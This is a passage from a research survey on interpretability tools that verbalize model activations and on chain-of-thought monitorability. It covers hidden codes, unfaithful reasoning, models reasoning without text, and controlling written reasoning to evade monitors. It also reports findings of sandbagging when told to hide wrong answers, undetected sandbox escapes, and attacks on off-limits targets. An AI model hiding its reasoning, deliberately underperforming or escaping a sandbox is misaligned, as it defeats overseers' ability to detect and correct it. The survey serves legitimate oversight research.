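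Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the reconstructor could be used to separate true claims from false ones. They deleted one claim at a time from an explanation and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the results varied so much from claim to claim that an inspector can't use the test to decide whether to believe a particular sentence. Claims that recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens were also more likely to be true.

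*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, rather than deleting it, and counted how often the reconstruction got noticeably worse. This happened for only about 2 percent of 1,517 claims in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when the content words were masked, so it seems to depend much more on the general subject than on the facts. The 2 percent is a lower bound, because in a check with topics that the activations were known to contain, the method detected the topic only 28 percent of the time.

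Lek and colleagues identify one reason training doesn't reward more precise explanations. The reconstructor makes a single guess, so information helps only if it changes the best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half the possibilities. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared error is equally likely to be 0 or 4, for an average of 2. The same guess would also have an average error of 2 without the explanation, so training doesn't reward the verbalizer for providing it.

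Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. If the noisy version lies between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the word "horizontal" now helps the reconstructor recover (1, 0). Most claims still failed the check, but the share that was unsupported or contradicted was lower than in reruns of the standard method. It fell from 84 to 72 percent for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78 to 61 percent for Gemma-3-12B and from 81 to 73 percent for Apertus-v1.5-8B.

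Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones, but doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. For a notice about a university's Korean language program, the ordinary NLA's explanation included a made-up student club in Chicago, while the supervised one's referred to an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training made claims about the text substantially more accurate and caused much less vagueness. But a judge can reward only claims that it can check against a text, so this method doesn't directly train the verbalizer to be accurate about the model's reasons.

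### Hidden codes

The verbalizer and the reconstructor learn together, so they could come to use words in ways nobody else would understand. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "wet" and "dry" whenever it described an activation that represented wet or dry streets. If the reconstructor learned to swap them back, it would do just as well, but a human reader would be wrong every time. Denamganaï proved that any consistent relabeling of this kind leaves every reconstruction score unchanged. Even a perfect score therefore can't show that a reader who takes the words at face value will understand them correctly.

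Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes in the explanations by altering the text before reconstruction. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. These changes would have broken a code that relied on word order, exact phrasing or English spelling. Condensing the explanations to two or three sentences, or removing contradictions, lowered the score substantially, but this also removed information, so the drop is not clear evidence of a code.

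The wet-and-dry code would pass all of these tests, because a paraphrase or translation of "dry" still means dry. Such a code is unlikely in practice because the NLAs start from summaries that use words normally, and researchers would notice a wholesale switch when they compared explanations with prompts. A switch limited to a few words about the model's own processing would be harder to notice.

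Codes did appear when Dingeto trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose content he knew exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false wording. He then substituted a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. The original reconstructor had depended on 53 to 89 percent of the statements that carried a code, and the new one depended on 8 to 23 percent. The share for true statements did not fall like this, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse.

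Denamganaï made a similar substitution with two of Anthropic's released NLAs. For Qwen2.5-7B, an outside reconstructor performed as well as the original when given the explanations. For Gemma-3-12B, the original did better on some tests, which suggests that the explanation generator and its reconstructor had developed some private conventions. The evidence against hidden codes is therefore good for the Claude models but mixed for the open models.

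A verbalizer can also help the reconstructor by quoting the prompt, which is neither a code nor an explanation. The reconstructor contains the same kind of layers as the target, so it can run the quoted words through them and arrive at a similar activation. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that received activations from 12 consecutive positions. The longest passage its explanations copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens of the text, instead of an explanation, reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.64. That is within the range Anthropic reported for its full NLAs, though on a different model.

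### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not establish that an explanation is true. They imagine an explanation in which an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation by when it occurs, while the second half describes what it does. The reconstructor may need only the first half. If someone replaced the second half with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

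Their main example returns to the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One could describe the intermediate step as "the state where Dallas is" or as "the Lone Star State", both of which refer to Texas. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reconstructor recovers only Texas from each phrase, so both get the same score. A reader can learn from the first phrase how the model got from Dallas to Austin. The second is also true of Texas, but a reader would learn from it only which state the model had represented, not why. Real activations contain much more than Texas, as Šekrst and Geld acknowledge, so the two phrases would not score exactly alike. The example requires only that they could score alike for reasons unrelated to what they explain.

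They interpret the deletion experiment in the same way. False claims related to the text helped the reconstructor more than unrelated false claims did. They argue that a reconstructor that responded to truth would treat all false claims alike. The difference is consistent with a reconstructor that responds to how close the words come to the right subject. All the deleted claims were about the prompt, so the experiment didn't test any statement about what the model was doing.

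Zhang and Turner tested this more directly a few months before Šekrst and Geld published their argument. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B in the same way, except that one started from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. In summarizing an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the NLA that started from false summaries reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the other, although 99.3 percent of its claims were implausible. Even for the other NLA, only 7.6 percent of claims were plausible, down from 21 percent before reinforcement learning.

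This is strong evidence that good reconstruction doesn't require true statements, at least for one small model. The text wasn't arbitrary, however, because Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly even when everything else was false. That word matters a great deal for reconstruction, since an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. Training also removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting summary, the sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 training steps. The reconstruction reward discourages irrelevant text much more effectively than false text.

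The natural reply to Šekrst and Geld is that editing an explanation can change what the model does. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" or "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, the model's rhymes or numbers often changed to match. If the descriptive words played no role, editing them should not have had this effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept the results but attribute them to the intervention. They argue that a word like "penalty" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, and that adding the resulting direction affects the model. This shows that the state is related to the choice, but the state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give a certain kind of answer, and the same edit might work on all of these. They make a similar point about evaluation awareness. The measured rate fell when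 researchers made prompts more realistic, but it would also have fallen if the activations had represented only that a prompt looked artificial, without any belief about being tested.

Their answer is right about the reconstruction score, which would have been the same if nobody had run the model again. It is a weaker objection to NLAs as a tool, because the researchers could use the explanation to decide what to edit and to predict the direction of the change. Someone who wants to know whether to expect even or odd numbers may not care whether "belief" is the right word. The choice of word matters more if the claim is that a model intends to deceive, since people would respond differently to an intention than to an association with deception.

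Testing an explanation by editing it also requires a comparison with edits from other problems. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* (Hu and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a math problem that Gemma-3-27B got wrong. The explanation suggested that the model had looked for the smallest Carmichael number, which matched the model's answer but was not what the problem asked for. When the researchers corrected this mistake in the explanation and steered the model with the difference, it could produce the correct answer. However, a direction made in the same way from a different problem also worked 17 percent of the time, so the correct answer alone does not confirm the explanation. Claude Opus could also easily guess the mistake without the explanation.

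Denamganaï tested identification and truth separately. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent rivals with one or two claims changed. Monitors then ranked the accounts using different evidence. The score runs from 0, for a monitor that received evidence from the wrong conversation, to 100 percent for a perfect ranking:

| Task and evidence | Improvement over mismatched evidence |
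|---|---|
| Find the right conversation, from Qwen's explanations or activations | 58–74% |
| Tell the true account from its rivals, from Qwen's explanations | 12% |
| Tell the true account from its rivals, from Gemma's explanations | about 25% |
| Tell the true account from its rivals, from the transcript | 92–100% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, the monitor is a language model. It could tell from the explanations roughly what a conversation was about, but could rarely tell which of two similar accounts was true. In another test, a hint in the prompt sometimes caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint.

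### What the explanations leave out

An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 means that 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations is missing from the reconstruction. Some of the missing variation may be unimportant, but the score doesn't measure how much. It weights each difference by its size, and even a small difference may decide whether the model answers 7 or 8.

The FVE also depends on which activations researchers test. In the earlier example, the NLA had an average error of 0.12 and always guessing the average activation gave an error of 0.40, so the FVE was 0.70. Suppose the activations instead come from a single math problem with different prices filled in, and are so similar that guessing their average gives an error of only 0.05. If the NLA's error is still 0.12, its FVE is 1 − 0.12/0.05, or −1.4.

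Hu and Greenblatt tested released NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B by varying the price of a can of soup in a question about how many cans someone could buy with a dollar. For all three models, the average activation was closer to the real one than the NLA's reconstruction was. The reconstructions for Gemma still clearly varied with the price, so the explanations didn't necessarily ignore it. But an inspector can't infer from the overall score that an explanation has captured a difference this small.

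The researchers also checked whether the explanations revealed how the models solved problems without writing out any steps. On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma gave 45 correct answers. The explanations mentioned the answer in 84 percent of these cases, usually alongside something that could have led to it, but only 16 percent contained anything like a chain of reasoning. When Gemma was wrong, only 6 percent of the explanations hinted at a mistake that might account for the answer. Some steps may be missing because the models didn't reason much on these problems. The content that did appear may not have come from the model's reasoning, because when Claude Sonnet 4.6 made up explanations from the problem statements alone, the best of ten attempts allowed the activations to be reconstructed as well as the real explanation did.

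A standard NLA also translates activations from only one layer, so it can miss information in other layers. In the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, explanations from a later layer never mentioned reward models. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar problem with models trained to conceal words such as "snow" and "moon". For six of these models, an NLA trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it had never trained on one. They then built a version that receives activations from 28 layers at once, which detected information from early layers better and did about as well or better on their other tests. But it still had to reconstruct only layer 24, so training doesn't directly reward it for mentioning information that matters only in other layers.

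Long conversations are also difficult to cover. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations over a stretch of text so that one explanation could cover many tokens. This made the concealed words harder to find, because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply. Averaging made fabrications easier to find as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage, because signs that the model had invented a fact appeared throughout that passage. An inspector who doesn't know what to look for can't choose the right length in advance.

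More training doesn't reliably make explanations more complete. Averaged over 12 training runs, explanations got better during the first 100 steps at revealing methods for math problems and the period of a text, then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with other details that helped the reconstructor more. Verbalizers trained to answer questions can also omit information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to report particular concepts even when an activation represents them.

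### Concepts without words

Some information may be missing because the model can't put it into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden backdoor, which behave differently when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The researchers don't know how much this limits NLAs, but it did not seem to hinder their audits.

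A language may also lack a word for a concept that a model uses. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about research by John Hewitt and colleagues, describes a way to add one, called neologism learning. Researchers freeze a language model and train only the embedding of a new word. For example, they collect very short answers to various questions and train the word "~concept" so that a request for "a ~concept answer" produces answers like these. They can then ask the model what the word means.

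When researchers asked the small model Gemma-3-4B for synonyms, it suggested "lack", among other words. They had expected something like "concise" and took this for a failure. They then tested the word by asking the model for a tiramisu recipe and adding, "Give me a lack answer." The model replied, "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same clipped style, so "lack" was the better description for this model. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the word similarly, but less strikingly. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym.

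This result makes it harder to judge whether a description is true. The model's description of the new word was wrong by the ordinary meaning of "lack", but judged by its effect on the model, it was more accurate than the description a person would have chosen. An inspector who rejected every odd phrase in an explanation would therefore lose some good descriptions, but would often have no idea what the phrases meant if they accepted them.

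Models can also describe new words at greater length, but these descriptions vary. For a word trained on incorrect answers, one description mentioned a complete lack of understanding, and another mentioned truncated sentences and random characters. Researchers can test which description produces the right behavior by putting each one in a prompt in place of the new word. They can do this because they know which examples the word was trained on. For an unfamiliar pattern in an activation, somebody would first have to find examples of it.

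Examples can sometimes replace the description. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They selected concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and collected positions that illustrated each one. Four grandmasters studied these positions with AlphaZero's moves, then did better on other positions of the same kind. They had learned something from the program's internal state without anyone naming it. But four players are a small sample, and few safety questions have both experts who can practice on them and a game that shows whether those experts have understood.

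### Reading a description that nobody has checked

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes in NLA explanations and confirming anything important by another method. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in the cases where it is least needed. When Claude answered in Russian, for example, researchers could search its training data for a cause. But if a model that nobody altered on purpose has a hidden goal or a strategy of deception, there may be no record of it to find.

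One proposal is that an explanation should list statements that identify an activation separately from statements about what it does, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until someone has tested them. Researchers could start by editing a statement and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score provides no support for the statement. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations and see whether its behavior changes as the statement predicts. This would be practical for a few important claims, but not for the thousands of explanations that a long conversation can produce.

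A measure of confidence could help to choose which claims to test. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five such measures on models with secret words. For free-text answers, the best measure was how often twenty sampled answers agreed. But agreement can't rule out a shared error. If a verbalizer learned in its own training that Mill Lane is slippery, all twenty answers may mention this whether or not the assistant represented it.

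Suppose an inspector finds an explanation that describes a model as hiding a mistake from whoever grades its work, but can't test whether this is true. If related phrases recur at many positions, the inspector can reasonably infer that the activations represent something to do with grading or mistakes, and examine that part of the model's work more closely. The explanation alone doesn't justify concluding that the model intends to hide anything, or predicting what it would do if nobody graded it. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools for reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behavior.

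If none of the explanations mentions grading, the inspector can infer even less. The model may have represented grading at another layer or position, or in a part of the activation that the text did not capture, as with the hints that Denamganaï's probe detected but the explanations never mentioned.

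## Whether a model's written reasoning carries its computation

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers. The model takes this text back in as input, so a mistake in it can affect the answer, whereas a verbalizer's explanation can be wrong without affecting the model it describes. A chain of thought is working text, like the entries in the walking assistant's graph, and researchers have tested it far more than any other kind. Developers also rely on it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical for one advanced AI agent to review another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them.

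AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought can help with this even if it is incomplete. For example, someone checking whether a coding agent cheated needs only the sentence in which it plans to cheat.

### Why hard problems need written steps

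A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers and then outputs the next token. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that researchers call the amount of thinking a model can do in one pass its depth. He compares the chain of thought to the working a student writes down during a hard math problem. The model writes an intermediate result, then reads it back for the next step.

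Suppose a problem takes twelve steps, each needing the result of the one before, and a network can carry out three of them in one pass. The network needs four passes and has to write down at least three intermediate results. In an ordinary transformer, activations can't replace these written results. A layer can use activations from earlier positions in the text, but only from the layers below it, so a result computed near the top can reach the bottom layers in a later pass only as a written token.

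On a twelve-step problem like this, someone who reads the text sees intermediate results the model needed. But a network that can do six steps per pass has to write only one intermediate result, and a network that can do twelve can answer correctly without writing any.

Models can answer easy questions without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example in which researchers asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right name. Since the text had nothing to do with the question, Astra must have recalled the name in its activations. Models usually write something more relevant, but on a question this easy, relevant text may carry just as little of the computation.

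Training can also make a model's written reasoning revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from several leading AI companies, points out that reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning, much as it shapes activations, only through its contribution to that answer. The reasoning may therefore contain things that training discourages in answers, such as an intention to misbehave. According to Hashim, OpenAI reported in 2025 that reading chains of thought had helped it catch misaligned behavior while training a new model.

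This advantage depends on developers not rewarding the model for how its written reasoning reads. A model penalized for writing "I'll skip the test" can avoid the penalty by running the test or by skipping it without saying so.

### Planted hints and predicted answers

A model may give reasons that omit what influenced its answer, like the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings. Hint experiments test for this by planting a clue in the prompt. If the clue changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the sample questions in a prompt so that the right answer was always (A). The models they tested became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but gave other reasons for choosing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer,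 the reasoning mentioned the hint less than half the time.

These experiments showed that a chain of thought can omit what decided the answer. They are weaker evidence about hard problems, because a clue that gives away the answer makes a problem easy, and a model can use the clue without writing anything down.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also objects that hint tests rely on a weakness that disappears as models improve. If a model never follows the hint, the test reveals nothing about its explanations. The researchers instead used their prediction test, which measures how much an explanation helps an observer guess the model's answer to a slightly changed question. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven existing datasets on subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs, and moral dilemmas. In most datasets, the paired questions differed in at most two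 details, such as a patient's age and blood pressure.

Five language models acted as observers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers predict 70 percent of the answers correctly without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 0.3.

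All 18 models in the study scored above zero, from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped the observers more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information about the model that an outsider could not guess from its answer.

However, between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve into the men. Most failures did not look like attempts to hide a bias. When the models predicted people's incomes, a change in education made a misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, while changes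 in sex, race or age made almost no difference.

The best model's explanations achieved less than 40 percent of the possible improvement. Even a perfect score would not show that the text carried the computation. A model could weigh patients' age entirely in its activations, then accurately write that it considers older patients to be at higher risk. The prediction test measures whether an explanation accurately describes the model's behavior, which is what many inspectors want to know, but it can't determine whether the model needed the text.

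### GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol

In late 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's chains of thought could be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning generally easy to monitor. Six months later, it released GPT-6 Astra and reported in the system card that the model was substantially less monitorable than earlier models.

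Part of the evidence comes from a set of tests introduced with the 2025 results and described in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Some are a current form of the hint experiment, in which researchers change something in a task and ask a monitor, usually another language model, whether the change influenced the answer. Others ask whether the model used a particular method, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies two rates:

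score = share of real cases detected × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that detects 80 percent of the real cases and clears 90 percent of the others scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Monitors that could read only the chain of thought scored lower for Astra than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra wrote less. It more often left its reasoning empty or nearly empty, without the evidence that monitors needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length.

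In two of the tests, a gap remained even then. In one, which involved patients' opinions in health questions, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent rationale. Yet Astra acknowledged the influence in its final answers more often than Sol did. An inspector who assumed that private reasoning always reveals more than the final answer would have checked the wrong text.

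The system card also includes tests of what the two models can do without writing, or while controlling what they write. AISI ran some of them:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of math problems solved without written steps (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Followed an instruction about the form or content of its reasoning (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Followed such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
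| Deliberate wrong answers that a monitor detected from the reasoning, after OpenAI told the model to hide them | nearly 100% | under 11% |

The minutes are an estimate of how long a strong student would need to solve a competition problem that the model gets right half the time. AISI cautioned that Astra's figure may be too high because Astra may have been trained on some of the problems or similar ones.

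OpenAI uses the term "controllability" for a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning. The instructions were harmless, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words, but a model that can follow them might also be able to leave out a thought that a monitor would catch. One instruction was to alternate between uppercase and lowercase letters while solving a physics problem. The older GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether to obey, and then didn't. Astra complied immediately and got the right answer. Control becomes harder as the text gets longer, and OpenAI's percentages are for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 1.7 percent of the time at that length.

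For the last row of the table, OpenAI told the models to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test. When it added only that someone was monitoring the reasoning, Astra was about as easy to catch as before. In a different experiment, where Astra had to attack a planted target, a similar remark made it write less, and monitors that could read only its reasoning caught it less often. A monitor that could also see its actions detected every successful attack. Seeing actions helps less when the misconduct is a wrong answer, because a deliberate mistake looks the same as an honest one.

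The clearest evidence that text still carries some of the computation comes from harder math problems. OpenAI chose ones that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly during a programming task. A monitor that could see both the reasoning and the actions always noticed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports no evidence that Astra hid its reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text. The risk of evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as the argument about depth predicts. But this reassurance applies to fewer problems as models become able to solve more of them without writing.

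Most of these results show what Astra can do when told to evade a monitor, not how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI rates Astra's conduct as better than Sol's. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for Sol. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, so part of the improvement could come from less revealing text. Tests that check for a specific action avoid this problem. In one, Sol attacked an off-limits target in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

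AISI also read Astra's reasoning and could generally understand it, although it was more compressed than Sol's and had more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI had preliminary evidence that the text becomes less readable late in long tasks. Outside users normally receive a summary instead of the reasoning itself, and in AISI's long cybersecurity tests, up to 80 percent of the summaries were missing.

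### What is known about the causes

Shortly before Astra's release, *The Information*, citing an anonymous source, reported that OpenAI had built it with recurrent depth. A recurrent-depth network runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes the next token. In the twelve-step example, going through the layers twice would raise the number of steps per pass from three to six, so the model would have to write one intermediate result instead of three.

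OpenAI has not confirmed the report. According to Hashim, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and did not deny that it uses recurrence. Hashim takes this to suggest that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. But GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the comparison does not show how much deeper Astra's computation is than Sol's. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which called for developers to report on monitorability.

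The test results therefore show that Astra can do much more without writing than Sol can, but not that it has a recurrent design or that such a design causes the difference. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its text. That statement does not cover Astra's ability to reason without text, although the two abilities increased together. Astra's control over its text grew especially during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and in September it was still looking for the cause.

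OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) separately examined models' ability to reason without text and their ability to control their written reasoning. Models reasoned better without text when their base version, the model before reinforcement learning, had lower perplexity, meaning it predicted text better. Some architecture changes also improved reasoning without text. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

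The finding about perplexity matters most for the future of written reasoning, because developers lower perplexity to make models more capable. Avoiding recurrent designs would therefore not stop models from getting better at reasoning without text. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It also called the abilities to reason without text and to disguise reasoning imperfect stand-ins for monitorability. A model may have either ability and still write out the steps it uses.

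The trend is not confined to OpenAI's models, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 has also become much better at reasoning without text.

Developers can also damage written reasoning by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence mostly reassuring. The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. That assessment covers only this incident, and heavier or deliberate grading could do more harm.

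Training can also make reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final training stage that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression, one through training against a monitor and one through training on artificial documents.

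The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one. Mutual information alone can't guarantee plain language, because a private code could also be highly informative about the output, as the leaky concept scores were about the birds. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses by models whose reasoning nobody had degraded, which is better evidence that monitors can read the reasoning. Whether it would work on a model as capable as Astra is unknown.

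### The AI Security Institute's December report

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, about how oversight could weaken. AISI then tracked the properties that monitoring depends on while testing new models before release. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

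The Chinese news article *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Astra, without written steps, solved competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from AISI's estimate of 30.9 minutes in September. Earlier models managed problems of about 6 minutes at most. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested such omissions only with explicit instructions and has no figures for how often they happen in ordinary use.

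Another experiment used monitors that could see a model's actions but not its reasoning. All monitors that rely on text and actions would have this limitation if models stopped writing down their reasoning. The researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the version with the weakest protection, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent, and a newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, did so in 32 percent.

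Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so it succeeded in about 16 percent of all runs (0.36 × 0.45 ≈ 0.16). AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the results are weak evidence of how the released model behaves. But they suggest that watching actions is not an adequate replacement for reading reasoning, at least when the forbidden action is simple. The monitors caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions, much as OpenAI's monitors caught Astra whenever it had to do long calculations.

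According to 凤凰网科技, AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### What carries over to concept graphs and stored notes

None of these experiments involved a concept graph. But any text a system works with, including a chain of thought, can reveal how the system reached its answer only if the system needed the text to reach it.

In the walking assistant, this first affects the steps between the entries. The assistant's current language model might write that it is raining, that Mill Lane has a polished stone surface, and that wet stone is slippery, and then recommend High Street. A more capable model could go directly from the entries to "High Street". An inspector could still read every entry, but would no longer see how the model combined them. If the assistant also listed the entries it had used, the inspector would also need to test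 whether that list was faithful.

The entries themselves serve another purpose, which is to supply facts. No amount of depth lets a network work out that the council resurfaced Mill Lane last spring. If that is not in the training data, the model has to get it from the graph. Entry 3, on wet polished stone, is different because a capable model already knows it. The table shows how the need for each kind of text might change as the language model improves:

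| Text | Why the system might need it | With a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps toward an answer | too many steps for one pass | need declines |
| General fact, such as entry 3 | the model may not know it | need probably declines |
| Recent or local fact, such as the new asphalt | it is not in the training data | need remains |
| Plan that an agent carries over to the next day | its weights don't change between sessions | need remains, unless the agent can make the same plan again |

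Only the first row has been measured directly. The second has some support from Zhao and colleagues, whose agents often did as well when the researchers removed or scrambled their general lessons. The other two rows are inferences from how such systems work. If the last row is right, it strengthens the case for language agents, although an agent could work out the same harmful plan again each day without storing it.

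Training might also reshape stored text as it can reshape reasoning, though this is more speculative. If developers trained an agent for results and let it write its own notes, training would favor whatever wording helped the agent, and the notes might become as compressed as Astra's reasoning. If developers also penalized alarming notes, the agent might learn to leave things out. Training would not affect a graph in this way if people wrote it or a program copied it from council surveys and maps. It would still affect the language model that reads the graph, so even if the entries were plain, the model could give advice for reasons that appear nowhere in the text.

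An engineer could adapt the experiments on written reasoning to measure how much the assistant depends on its graph. The engineer could switch off the written steps and ask the same questions to see how much the model can do in one pass. The hint experiment could be repeated by adding an entry that changes the advice, such as a report of a broken handrail, and checking whether the assistant mentions it. In the prediction test, an observer could read the retrieved entries and predict the advice for a slightly different question, such as the same walk on a dry day. The engineer would have to repeat these tests after replacing the language model, because the new one may be able to answer without text that the old one relied on.
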